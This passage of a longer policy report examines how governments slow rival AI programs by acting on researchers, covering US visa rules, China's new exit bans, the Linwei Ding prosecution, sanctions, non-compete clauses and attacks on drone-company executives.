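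The study period ends before the proclamation, so the study measures the effect of a worsening climate rather than a ban. A student denied an American visa because of defence ties may also have trouble getting into Britain or Australia, and so may be more likely to stay in China than the students in the study.

When the United States refuses a work visa, the job sometimes moves abroad. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2024) found that multinational companies hired about four extra people at their foreign offices for every ten H-1B applications the United States rejected, especially in China, India and Canada. If the job moves to an American company's laboratory in Beijing, the company still gets the work, but the worker gains skills in a city where a Chinese competitor can hire that worker.

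Refusing students can deprive the United States of scientists and engineers who would have stayed. As a rough calculation, suppose the proclamation turns away 4,000 students a year, and about nine in ten would have stayed in America, as earlier Chinese doctoral graduates did. The United States then loses 3,600 scientists and engineers a year to stop 400 from taking their training home. The true ratio is probably less extreme, because people with defence ties may be more likely to go back, and fewer people stay after a master's degree than after a doctorate. But the proclamation doesn't remove even those 400 from China's workforce, since they may get their doctorates in China or Singapore instead.

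### Qian Xuesen

The best-known case of an American restriction helping a rival is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whose life Chang recounts in *Thread of the Silkworm* (1995). Qian moved from China to the United States in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and advised the American military on missiles. In 1950 the government withdrew his security clearance because the FBI suspected that he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. He could no longer do much of his research, so he prepared to return to China.

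Customs officers seized Qian Xuesen's papers, and immigration officers locked him up for about two weeks. The government then ordered his deportation but also forbade him to leave, because officials feared what he knew about rockets. He spent five years under surveillance, teaching at the California Institute of Technology and unable to travel far from Los Angeles. The Eisenhower administration let him leave in 1955, while it was negotiating with China over Americans held there.

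Dan Kimball, a former US secretary of the navy, called the treatment of Qian "the stupidest thing this country ever did". China put Qian in charge of its new missile research academy in 1956, tested a missile with a nuclear warhead ten years later and launched its first satellite in 1970.

Qian had help building China's missiles. The Soviet Union supplied rockets, drawings and engineers until 1960, and many other Chinese scientists came home from the West in the 1950s. China would probably have had missiles without him, though perhaps some years later.

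The five years in Los Angeles achieved what officials wanted in a narrow sense, because they kept Qian away from China until much of his secret knowledge was out of date. But China gained most from his ability to plan a large research program and train people for it, which goes out of date much more slowly. He had applied for American citizenship in 1949, so the United States could probably have kept him by leaving his clearance alone.

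### Would holding researchers back have delayed DeepSeek?

Frazier describes a modern version of holding a foreign scientist. About a quarter of the roughly 200 researchers behind DeepSeek had spent time at American institutions, so the United States could perhaps have delayed the company by monitoring those 50 or so people and impeding their return to China. Frazier uses this example to illustrate how much a small group can matter, and explicitly says he is not endorsing it.

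If the 50 were average members of a group of 200, they supplied a quarter of its effective research labour. In the model used earlier, with equal weights for people and chips and a year to replace the researchers, losing all 50 at once would have delayed DeepSeek by about three and a half weeks. If each had been worth two of their colleagues, the delay would have been between five and six weeks.

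DeepSeek started only in 2023, though, so if these researchers had been impeded from returning, it would have hired other people from the beginning rather than suddenly losing staff. If those people had been a fifth less productive, the company's research labour would have been 5 per cent lower and its progress about 2.5 per cent slower, a delay of two weeks over the 18 months between its founding and the release of R1. The delay would be longer if a few of the 50 had an insight that nobody else at the company would have had, but neither their employment records nor their citations can show that.

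American officials would also have had to pick out the right 50 people years in advance, before DeepSeek existed. With what they knew then, they would have had to hold thousands of people to catch these 50, or fewer than 50 if some of the recorded American affiliations are wrong.

American immigration regulations still let officials stop a foreigner from leaving if the departure would harm the country's interests. But if officials had used this power against visitors who had done nothing wrong, far fewer foreign students would have come, and the United States depends on those students much more than China does. Some of the 50 would have stayed in America for a good job and a residence permit. Their work would then have helped an American employer, and the offer would not have deterred foreign students.

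### How China's travel limits spread

China's controls on private AI researchers began as advice. Around the start of March 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. According to The Next Web, officials feared that travellers would leak technical information, American companies would buy valuable technology, or the United States would detain executives as bargaining chips. The fear of detention was realistic because Canada had arrested the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou in 2018 at America's request.

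Later that month some DeepSeek staff began handing in their passports to the company. The formal reason was that their work might give them access to state or commercial secrets. The Next Web reports that companies sometimes present the practice as their own policy and sometimes as government guidance.

The Chinese government had long restricted travel by managers of state-owned companies, scientists in sensitive fields and some leading academics. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that similar limits now applied at private AI companies, including Alibaba. People who do advanced AI work and whom officials consider strategically important need approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026).

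The Next Web, summarising the same report, emphasises the surrender of passports and expects the controls to reach several thousand researchers. The difference between the two accounts matters because a researcher who gets approval and a passport back for a week can still attend a conference. The system's severity therefore depends on how often officials refuse, and China publishes no figures on refusals.

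### The founders of Manus

China has also imposed an exit ban on people who had already moved abroad. Two Chinese nationals founded Manus, which makes AI agents, in Beijing and then moved it to Singapore, partly to avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion.

The following March, China's economic planning agency called the founders to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign-investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). In April the government demanded that Meta undo the purchase.

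Meta complied. Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. In September Manus was operating independently again under its original team, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

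China succeeded in taking the company away from an American owner. The ban helped, but it worked only because the founders went to Beijing when the agency asked. Other Chinese founders who live abroad now have a strong reason to decline such an invitation, and perhaps to stop visiting China. The government was enforcing a decision about a sale, so the case is weak evidence of how it would treat an ordinary researcher who wanted a foreign job.

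### The rules of September 2026

On 31 July 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a 19-article regulation on leaving and entering the country, which took effect on 15 September. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) lists its aims as standardising exit and entry administration, protecting travellers' rights and safeguarding national sovereignty, security and development. Article 4 sets out three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving, shown here in the translation from Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

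| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Police detention for getting travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Illegal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A national ministry, or the government of the person's home province | Six months to three years after the person's return |
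| Breaking rules on export controls, technology transfer or similar matters in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another national ministry | None stated |

The last ground poses the greatest risk to AI researchers. Article 4 names no industry, and expertise alone is not enough for an exit ban, because the person must also have broken a rule. Some reports have described this ground too broadly. Prior (2026), for example, writes in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* that the rules target specialists in batteries, rare earths and AI whose expertise threatens security. Song and Guan, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, conclude that officials may not keep somebody in China solely because of their occupation or employer.

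But such a rule may be easy to break. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether a conversation, a cloud folder or remote access to a computer could count as exporting controlled technology, and to take particular care when an employee joins a foreign competitor or a core team moves abroad. The rule can apply even if no harm to security has occurred. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that the grounds "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders will learn how China applies them only from actual cases, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

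Whoever imposes an exit ban must tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to challenge it. Under China's general administrative law, a person can normally ask the ministry to reconsider its decision or challenge the decision in court. But officials do not have to tell the person about the ban if doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. A researcher could therefore learn of a ban only at the airport, without being told the reason, and would have little to argue against in an appeal.

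The new rules add less power than the headlines suggested, because a law in force since 2013 already let ministries stop anyone who might endanger national security or interests from leaving, even if that person had broken no rule. CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises companies on export controls, thinks Article 4 of the new rules covers threats to national security in general and gives a clear legal basis for bans like the one reported in the Manus case. The article's wording is narrower, so the older law probably fits such cases better.

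Neither the old law nor the new rules set up the approval system that Bloomberg described. Song and Guan distinguish an employer's internal approval procedures from a formal ban that immigration officers enforce. On that reading, a researcher who travels without approval may be breaking a workplace rule rather than the law, though the distinction makes little practical difference if the employer holds the researcher's passport.

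Chinese officials deny that the rules are a general tightening. The immigration agency told the state newspaper *Global Times* that the rules would not restrict normal activities (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities*, 2026). This is plausible for most of the Chinese population but less reassuring for AI researchers, whose need for approval predates the rules.

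At the end of September, Bloomberg reported that the controls had reached families. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives now need approval even for short trips. Travel isn't banned completely, and nobody outside the government knows how many families are covered, but officials reportedly plan to add more people over time. A traveller whose family has to stay in China has a strong reason to come back. Iran had the same hold over Shahram Amiri, whose wife and son stayed in Iran.

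### What exit bans gain and what they cost

An exit ban protects a program against researchers defecting as well as being hired away, because the CIA's method of approaching scientists at conferences abroad works only if they attend. How much protection it gives depends on how many people would otherwise have left.

The end of the Soviet Union gives a rough idea of how many researchers an exit ban can keep from leaving. Borjas and Doran (2012) report in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* that nearly a tenth of Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the borders opened. If China's AI program lost a tenth of its research labour and needed a year to replace it, the formula gives a delay of about nine days. If China never replaced those people, the program would lose nearly three weeks every year.

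Chinese AI researchers have less reason to leave than mathematicians whose salaries had collapsed, so fewer would probably go. But foreign labs would make their best offers to the best researchers, the ones the Chinese government is trying to keep.

A ban also cuts researchers off from colleagues abroad, and such isolation has seriously harmed research in the past. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studied the First World War and the boycott of German and Austrian scientists that followed it. Scientists who had relied on the newest foreign research published fewer papers in top journals and produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations than those who had relied on research from their own countries. The most skilled scientists suffered the largest declines.

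Those scientists could not get foreign journals, whereas a researcher in Beijing today can read a new American paper within hours. Flynn and colleagues found that researchers in China were no less productive on average after they began to cite American work less. This suggests that isolation has done little harm so far. The harm could grow as American labs publish less, because conversation then becomes one of the few ways to learn what they are doing. The approval system covers the people who would learn the most from such conversations.

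Limits on travel are a more immediate problem for companies that expand abroad. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, expects limits on skilled workers to do China more harm than limits on capital. According to Prior, she argued that a company cannot easily replace an engineer who can't board a plane, or who refuses an overseas job for fear of an indefinite ban. Her example came from manufacturing, but an AI company that wants foreign customers or data centres also has to send people abroad.

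Exit bans may hurt China most by discouraging researchers abroad from returning. A Chinese researcher in California who is thinking of moving home now has to consider that they, their spouse and their children might not be able to leave again. China can lose more from this than it gains by preventing departures. About 4,500 Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors work outside China. If they return at the same rate as the 2019 group, 10% over six years, about 75 go back each year.

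If exit bans halved that number, China would lose nearly 40 researchers a year, and it would have to stop at least that many comparable people from leaving to make up the loss. That is only about 0.4 per cent of the 10,400 authors who work in China, so the bans could easily keep more researchers in the country than they deter from returning. But China's program could still end up weaker if the bans mostly retain ordinary researchers and deter future founders and senior leaders, like some of those who returned from the 2019 group.

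There is no data yet on which effect is larger. The controls on private companies are only months old, and people who decide against moving to Beijing rarely say so publicly. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, warned that the controls could erode confidence and encourage the outflows they are meant to stop, though he was speaking mainly about the wider economy.

Exit bans may also lead people to leave earlier. According to Bloomberg, as reported by Newtalk, some engineers may now have to choose early in their careers between sensitive work in China and a life abroad. Officials restrict people whose importance is already clear, so talented students can still leave, and they have more reason to do so before they become important enough to restrict.

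If that happens, a foreign lab that wants China's best researchers will have to recruit them as students, before they have trained a frontier model. American universities are the obvious place to recruit them, but the United States refuses visas to some of these students under Proclamation 10043, which keeps them in China without an exit ban.

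## Prosecution, sanctions and other legal pressure on researchers

Visa rules and exit bans limit where researchers can go. Governments can also limit what researchers do and whom they work for by making certain jobs illegal, bringing criminal charges, imposing sanctions or letting former employers sue. Most of these laws exist to protect secrets, and any delay to a rival's program is a side effect. An American rule issued in October 2022 came closer to having delay as its purpose.

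### The limits on Americans in China's chip industry

The rule was part of a package of export controls that also restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. It required "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips at factories in China. The term covers citizens, green-card holders and foreigners living in the United States, according to Semiconductor Digest. Fortune (2022) reported that American export controls on China had previously applied only to companies and other organisations.

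The rule covered only fairly advanced factories. The thresholds were 16 or 14 nanometres for logic chips, 128 layers for flash memory and 18 nanometres for working memory. The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren't going to work the same* (2022) interprets these thresholds as an attempt to freeze China's abilities at those levels, and notes that they matched what the Chinese companies SMIC, YMTC and CXMT could already make.

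Hundreds of executives and specialists in China's chip industry held American citizenship, according to a Nikkei Asia estimate that Fortune cited. Many had senior jobs. Evertiq reported that the founder of AMEC, which makes chipmaking machines, and at least six of its other top managers were American citizens.

Companies reacted within days. Naura, another Chinese maker of chip equipment, told its American employees to stop development work. Three American suppliers withdrew their American staff from China, and Americans at YMTC, CXMT and two other Chinese firms reportedly resigned. Early reports did not distinguish people who quit from those who stopped work while they waited for legal advice, so the number who left for good is unclear.

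A Chinese executive quoted by Sixth Tone expected key technical experts at CXMT, AMEC and SMIC to leave, but said that returnees in the industry had "a strong will to stay in China". American citizens could stay legally by giving up their citizenship, as AMEC's founder had done by 2025. AMEC's revenue nearly doubled between 2022 and 2024, partly because the export controls gave Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy domestic machines.

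The effect of losing these people is impossible to separate from the effect of losing the machines. Bloomberg's *US chip suppliers pull back from China's Yangtze Memory after Biden ban* (2022) reported that one analyst halved his forecast of SMIC's growth for the following year, but he was judging all the restrictions together. The suppliers' engineers were probably the most serious loss, because factories depend on them to install and repair machines that only the suppliers fully understand.

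A similar rule for AI would affect few people. At most about 150 of the 10,400 NeurIPS authors working in China took their first degrees in the United States. If the rule removed all 150 and they were average researchers, the earlier formula gives a delay of about a day. An unknown number of Chinese-born researchers also hold American passports or green cards, and the delay would be longer if some of them led important projects. But any of them could give up their American passport or green card and keep working.

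### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to counter economic espionage by China. Many of its academic cases concerned something other than espionage, usually a scientist's failure to disclose a Chinese post or income when applying for American grants. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2022 the Initiative had openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and criminally charged two dozen.

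The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, ran its own investigations. By July 2021 these involved at least 214 scientists, about 90 per cent of whom had received resources from China or worked there. Some lost their grants or their jobs.

The prosecutions had mixed results. Police arrested Gang Chen, an MIT mechanical engineer, in January 2021. His laboratory closed and his research group broke up, and a year later prosecutors dropped every charge. In other cases, juries convicted a Harvard chemist of lying about his links to China's Thousand Talents program and a Chinese intelligence officer of plotting to steal aircraft-engine secrets from GE Aviation.

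The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022 and replaced it with a strategy that also covered other hostile states. *The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022) argued that four years of work had turned up little or no evidence of trade secrets reaching China early. Thorp, who edited the *Science* journals, was writing mainly about universities, where most research is meant for publication. The GE case shows that the threat to companies was real.

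Fear spread far beyond the people under investigation. Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more, mostly because they feared that a mistake on a form could make them legally liable.

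The survey probably exaggerates the fear. Scientists who felt threatened had more reason to answer, and the researchers who ran the survey warn of this bias. Thinking about leaving is also much easier than leaving, and 89 per cent of respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

### Whether the China Initiative helped China

Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of the published version of the same study, reports that departures of scientists of Chinese descent from the United States increased by 75 per cent after the Initiative began. It counts 19,955 who began their careers in the United States and left between 2010 and 2021. The yearly number grew from 900 to 2,621, and the share who went to mainland China or Hong Kong grew from 48 to 67 per cent.

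Much of that increase would have happened anyway, because departures were already rising. The totals fit an average of about 1,400 departures a year up to 2018 and 2,450 a year afterwards. If the earlier trend had continued in a straight line, departures would have averaged about 2,150 a year in the later period. That leaves roughly 300 extra departures a year across all of science, perhaps 200 of them to China. The pandemic, hostility towards Asian Americans and better jobs in China may account for some of these.

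China gained a few very senior scientists. A computer scientist who ran a vision and machine-learning centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, returned to China and now leads an AI institute at Peking University. The Harvard chemist took a post in Shenzhen in 2025, after serving his sentence. His conviction had ended his American career, and without the prosecution he would probably have stayed at Harvard.

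The evidence of damage to American computer science is weaker. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) counted 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States, about half of whom had been professors for seven years or less. The paper presents this as a sign that political tension had driven out older colleagues. But the group had been growing by around 10 per cent a year, fast enough to double in about seven years, so half its members would be recent arrivals even if nobody had left.

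Scientists who stayed in the United States did less influential work. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with 78,086 whose foreign coauthors were in other countries. Relative to the second group, the first group's output of biomedical papers fell by about 2 per cent after 2018, and citations to those papers by about 10 per cent.

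Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison across science and engineering in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*. Scientists with Chinese coauthors received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year than the comparison group. By the end of 2021, 8 per cent of them had stopped publishing, against 5 per cent of the others, and the losses were heaviest in fields such as engineering and computing. Some of those who stopped publishing may have taken jobs in companies, in which case the United States would have kept their skills even though its universities lost their work. Other scientists changed topic, as Gang Chen did when he moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics.

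Chinese researchers' work also suffered. In *Scientific Isolation?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese researchers who had worked closely with Americans to those who had worked closely with Europeans. The first group's citations fell by about 6 per cent and its papers in top journals by about 9 per cent. Extrapolating to the whole country, the economists estimate that China published about 60,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 72,000.

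That national estimate is rough, because it assumes that lost collaborations did similar damage throughout Chinese science. Another study they cite found a considerably smaller effect. China's output in top journals also kept rising at about the same pace, and the lost collaborations reduced its overall number of papers by only 4 per cent.

The China Initiative seems to have slowed science in both countries, and it may have slowed China's more. Losses per researcher were similar, but in 2018 about 146,000 Chinese researchers were working with Americans, while 99,000 Americans were working with Chinese colleagues. However, the United States also lost some scientists permanently. None of this would have mattered much to a frontier AI lab, which does not depend on federal grants or co-write its most valuable results with foreign universities.

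### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-documented prosecution over frontier AI secrets is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, he copied confidential files to a personal cloud account. The files described Google's AI chips, the network connecting them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan.

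Ding told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Police arrested him in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that economic espionage, unlike trade-secret theft, requires proof that the accused meant to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would.

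In August the judge threw out former Google engineer Ding's espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved a link to the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a Shanghai talent program, in which he said he would help China reach an international level of computing power. The judge upheld the theft convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

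On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage convictions reinstated, and Ding is appealing the theft convictions.

Zhisuan almost certainly lost the full attention of its founder, Ding, from his arrest onwards, two and a half years before he was sentenced. But it was a small start-up with no known frontier model, so China's AI program lost little. The prosecution would have mattered far more if it had stopped useful files from reaching a large Chinese lab. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's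 Intent* (2026).

### Sanctions

On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up program MiraclePlus, which had given Zhisuan seed money, and on three entities linked to MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer invest in these companies or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified countermeasures, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MiraclePlus backs many young Chinese technology companies, so the sanctions could affect more people than Ding's imprisonment.

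The legal basis was a 2023 law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which also allows sanctions on individuals. The government first used it in February 2026, against a Russian broker and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Lawyers at Foley & Lardner see such sanctions as a way to punish people American courts cannot reach.

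Sanctions are a poor way to remove a researcher from a rival's program, because a sanctioned researcher in Beijing can still go to work, and an American company can no longer offer that person a job. The United Nations sanctioned the Iranian scientists Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani in 2007. Fakhrizadeh kept running weapons research until his death in 2020, and Abbasi-Davani later led Iran's atomic energy agency.

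### Civil suits and non-compete terms

A company's lawsuit can sometimes take a researcher off a rival's project faster than a prosecution can. In February 2017 Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, sued Uber, alleging that a former Google engineer had downloaded about 14,000 files before starting a company that Uber bought. In May a judge ordered Uber to keep him away from work on lidar, the laser sensors that many self-driving cars use to detect their surroundings, and Uber fired him that month.

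Uber settled with Waymo in February 2018 by giving it shares worth about $245 million. The engineer later pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft and received 18 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him before he served the term.

Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. The lawsuit had forced out a leading engineer and taken up a lot of management time, but one of the unit's test cars had also killed a pedestrian in 2018, and the unit was losing huge sums. The suit is better evidence of how quickly a court can remove one person (about three months here) than of how much the removal delayed the work.

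A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for a set period after leaving. California, where most of the leading American labs have their headquarters, enforces almost none of them. British courts will enforce reasonable ones, and *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used clauses lasting up to a year for some staff in Britain and paid them not to work during that time. China allows clauses of up to two years if the employer pays compensation.

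These terms delay the new employer's gain but don't restore the work the old employer has lost. In the earlier worked case, a rival that hired ten leading researchers gained about seven weeks in the first year, and a one-year non-compete would wipe out that gain. Enforcing the non-compete against a company in another country would be much harder, especially if that country's government wanted the researchers to start work.

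### Charges as leverage

An arrest can also give a government something to bargain with. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, in Vancouver at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Trump soon said he might intervene in the case if it would help him reach a trade deal with China. China detained two Canadians within days of her arrest.

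Meng spent almost three years on bail in Vancouver while she fought extradition. In September 2021 she reached an agreement with American prosecutors and flew home, and China released the two Canadians at once. She kept her job throughout, so Huawei lost less of her work than if she had been a researcher who needed a laboratory. The two Canadians spent those years in Chinese prisons, though Canada had only carried out an extradition request.

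An AI researcher would be easier to hold than Meng in one way, since few governments would treat the arrest of an unknown engineer as a national insult. But the rival could detain foreign researchers in return. Partly because of Meng's arrest, China has also advised its AI researchers to avoid the United States, which makes them harder to arrest.

Governments can also use criminal charges to recruit researchers, in place of the money and resettlement that the CIA offered Iranian nuclear scientists. Sirous Asgari, a materials scientist at Sharif University in Tehran, had spent a sabbatical at an American university. The FBI tried to recruit him as an informant, but he refused. When he flew to the United States in 2017, agents arrested him on charges of visa fraud and stealing trade secrets related to his sabbatical work. He says the charges were punishment for refusing.

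In November 2019 the judge acquitted Asgari after hearing only the prosecution's evidence. Immigration officers then detained him, and he caught Covid-19 in custody before he returned to Iran in June 2020. The case kept him from his research for three years, which would count as a success if the aim had been to deprive Iran of his work. But the FBI failed to recruit him as an informant, and the case gave Iranian scientists who heard about it a new reason to avoid American universities.

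### The case for enforcement

Stolen files can narrow a program's lead more than the loss of its people. In the worked case, losing ten leading researchers set a lab back about four weeks. A rival that copied two months' worth of the lab's results would gain about twice that time without hiring anyone. If prosecution deters even one such theft, it could protect more of the lab's lead than keeping all ten researchers would.

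Nobody can count the thefts that fear of prison prevented, so the size of this benefit is unknown. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* notes that technical collaboration between the two countries peaked in 2019, and takes this as a sign that American policies are working. The drop in joint papers does show that researchers changed their behaviour, but it is weak evidence that secrets are safer, because most of those papers would have been public.

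The government also has good reason to ask scientists about foreign income, because an agency that funds a laboratory needs to know whether another government is paying for the same work or has a claim on the results. Ding was prosecuted for theft, and Google's own records showed which files he had copied. In the disclosure cases, prosecutors relied on paperwork, where an honest mistake can look like a deliberate false statement.

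In the survey by Xie and colleagues, 445 scientists meant to avoid federal grants, and 84 per cent of them feared liability for errors in forms and disclosures. Letting scientists correct such errors without risking prosecution would remove much of that fear, and prosecutors could still charge anyone who copied a company's files.

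## Attacks on AI developers and the law of war

Attackers can harm people who are beyond the reach of courts and sanctions. In the summer of 2026, attackers badly wounded the heads of two Russian drone companies within a week. Some drones now use AI to find their targets, so attacks on drone makers are the closest thing yet to a campaign against people who build AI.

### Attacks on drone makers

On 29 July someone shot the owner of a drone company in Tula, a city south of Moscow. The Russian newspaper *Izvestia* (2026) reported that the FSB, Russia's security service, had joined the investigation. The article's headline used the phrase "killer sanctions" because the European Union had imposed sanctions on the company six days earlier. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, since Ukraine already had good reason to be interested in a maker of attack drones.

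On 4 August a car exploded near Yekaterinburg, 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow, gravely injuring the director of a drone factory and killing his driver (CBS News, *Russian drone factory director seriously injured in car explosion*, 2026). Early reports named no suspect.

An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Assassination Attempts Target AI Drone Developers in Russia-Ukraine War*, describes the victims as people behind "advanced AI-enabled drone programs". An AI system wrote that description, and the news reports give it little support. AP's *Russian drone factory director badly injured in car explosion* (2026) calls the factory's main product, a drone, "cheap and simple" and doesn't mention AI. Soldiers like the drone because it resists jamming.

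Other Russian drones do use AI. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes one that killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July. But nobody has publicly linked either of the wounded men to that drone.

Ukraine's drone industry has come under attack too. A Russian ballistic missile killed 10 people and injured 100 at a defence-technology exhibition near Kyiv, and in July Ukrainian authorities detained the exhibition's chief organiser (Dubovyk, 2026, *Chief Organizer of Drone Exhibition Struck by Russian Ballistic Missile*). In August Ukraine's security service said it had stopped a 63-year-old pensioner, acting on the FSB's orders, from bombing the car of a defence company's head (Taradiuk, 2026, *Ukraine thwarts FSB assassination plot against defense company head*).

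The best-documented plot took place in Germany, outside the war zone. German prosecutors have charged two people with spying on a businessman who supplied drones to Ukraine, in preparation for his assassination. Hyatt (2026), in *Two charged for assisting Russian assassination plot against German drone manufacturer*, writes that the surveillance allegedly began in December 2025 and that police arrested one of the suspects in March 2026. Prosecutors say the two worked with a foreign intelligence service, which the newspaper *Die Zeit* identified as Russian.

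In October Western intelligence services warned the heads of European defence companies that Russia was trying harder to kill them, according to five Financial Times sources cited in Meduza's *Russia is plotting to assassinate defense industry executives in Europe* (2026). An intelligence official said the main goal was psychological, to make people hesitate to do business with Ukraine, according to i24NEWS's *Russia steps up bid to assassinate European defence chiefs, intelligence agencies warn* (2026). Such a campaign could succeed without killing anyone important if it scared enough suppliers away from that business.

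None of these reports shows that an attack delayed a drone program, but the chief executive of the drone maker Draganfly expects that one could. According to a summary by the Ukrainian site ForUA (2026), he told Fox News that important updates can appear every few weeks, so losing a key engineer or manager might interrupt production and delay a weapon. He also expects AI specialists to become more important targets and thinks small private companies may be easier to attack than state programs.

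A drone company that loses its director for a month could well miss an update or two, but the army can buy from other suppliers in the meantime, and new ones appear quickly. The factory near Yekaterinburg began as a start-up only in 2023, according to IANS's *Russian Drone CEO Injured in Car Explosion* (2026). A government would find it harder to switch from a frontier AI lab, because such a lab has far fewer competitors in its own country.

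### Claims about AI researchers

The evidence that anyone has attacked a researcher because of their work on AI is much weaker. Among the cases that have attracted attention, only the Iranian AI expert killed by an explosion next door in June 2025 is known to have died in a military attack. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks he may not have been a target.

A year later a young Iranian AI researcher died in France. PressTV, an Iranian state television channel, blamed Israel in *Mystery surrounds death of Iranian AI pioneer in France* (2026), arguing that the death "fits neatly" into a long Israeli campaign against Iranian science. The suspicion is understandable because Israel has killed many Iranian scientists, but those killings can't establish how this man died.

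In April 2026 members of the US Congress asked the Department of Energy about scientists who had died or disappeared. Their letter cited "recent unconfirmed public reporting" about people with access to sensitive scientific information, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Lawmakers request briefing by DOE on 10 missing scientists* (2026). Many Americans have access to such information, and some of them die or go missing every year. Ten cases would suggest a pattern only if that number were well above the normal rate, or if the cases had more in common than the scientists' jobs.

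No state is confirmed to have killed someone for doing research at a frontier AI lab. A case could have gone undetected, because a competent intelligence service would try to make the killing look like an accident or an ordinary crime.

Attackers also conceal their role by using intermediaries. Russian military intelligence works through criminal networks, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Launches Manhunt for Europe's Top Defense Executives, FT Reports*. A hired criminal may not know who is paying, so even a confession may not identify the sponsor. The head of a company may also have business enemies, and wartime governments have an interest in blaming each other.

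Sometimes it isn't clear that an attack took place. On 1 October a journalist reported an attempt to kill a co-owner of the Ukrainian weapons company Fire Point, but warned that the information needed checking. The supposed victim replied that the rumours were "slightly exaggerated" (Myronyshena, 2026, *'Rumors are slightly exaggerated'*).

### Who counts as a lawful target

The law of war permits killing only in an armed conflict. If one state's agents kill a researcher in another country during peacetime, they commit murder under that country's law, and their government violates that country's sovereignty. A state may use force to defend itself against an armed attack, but training an AI model isn't one.

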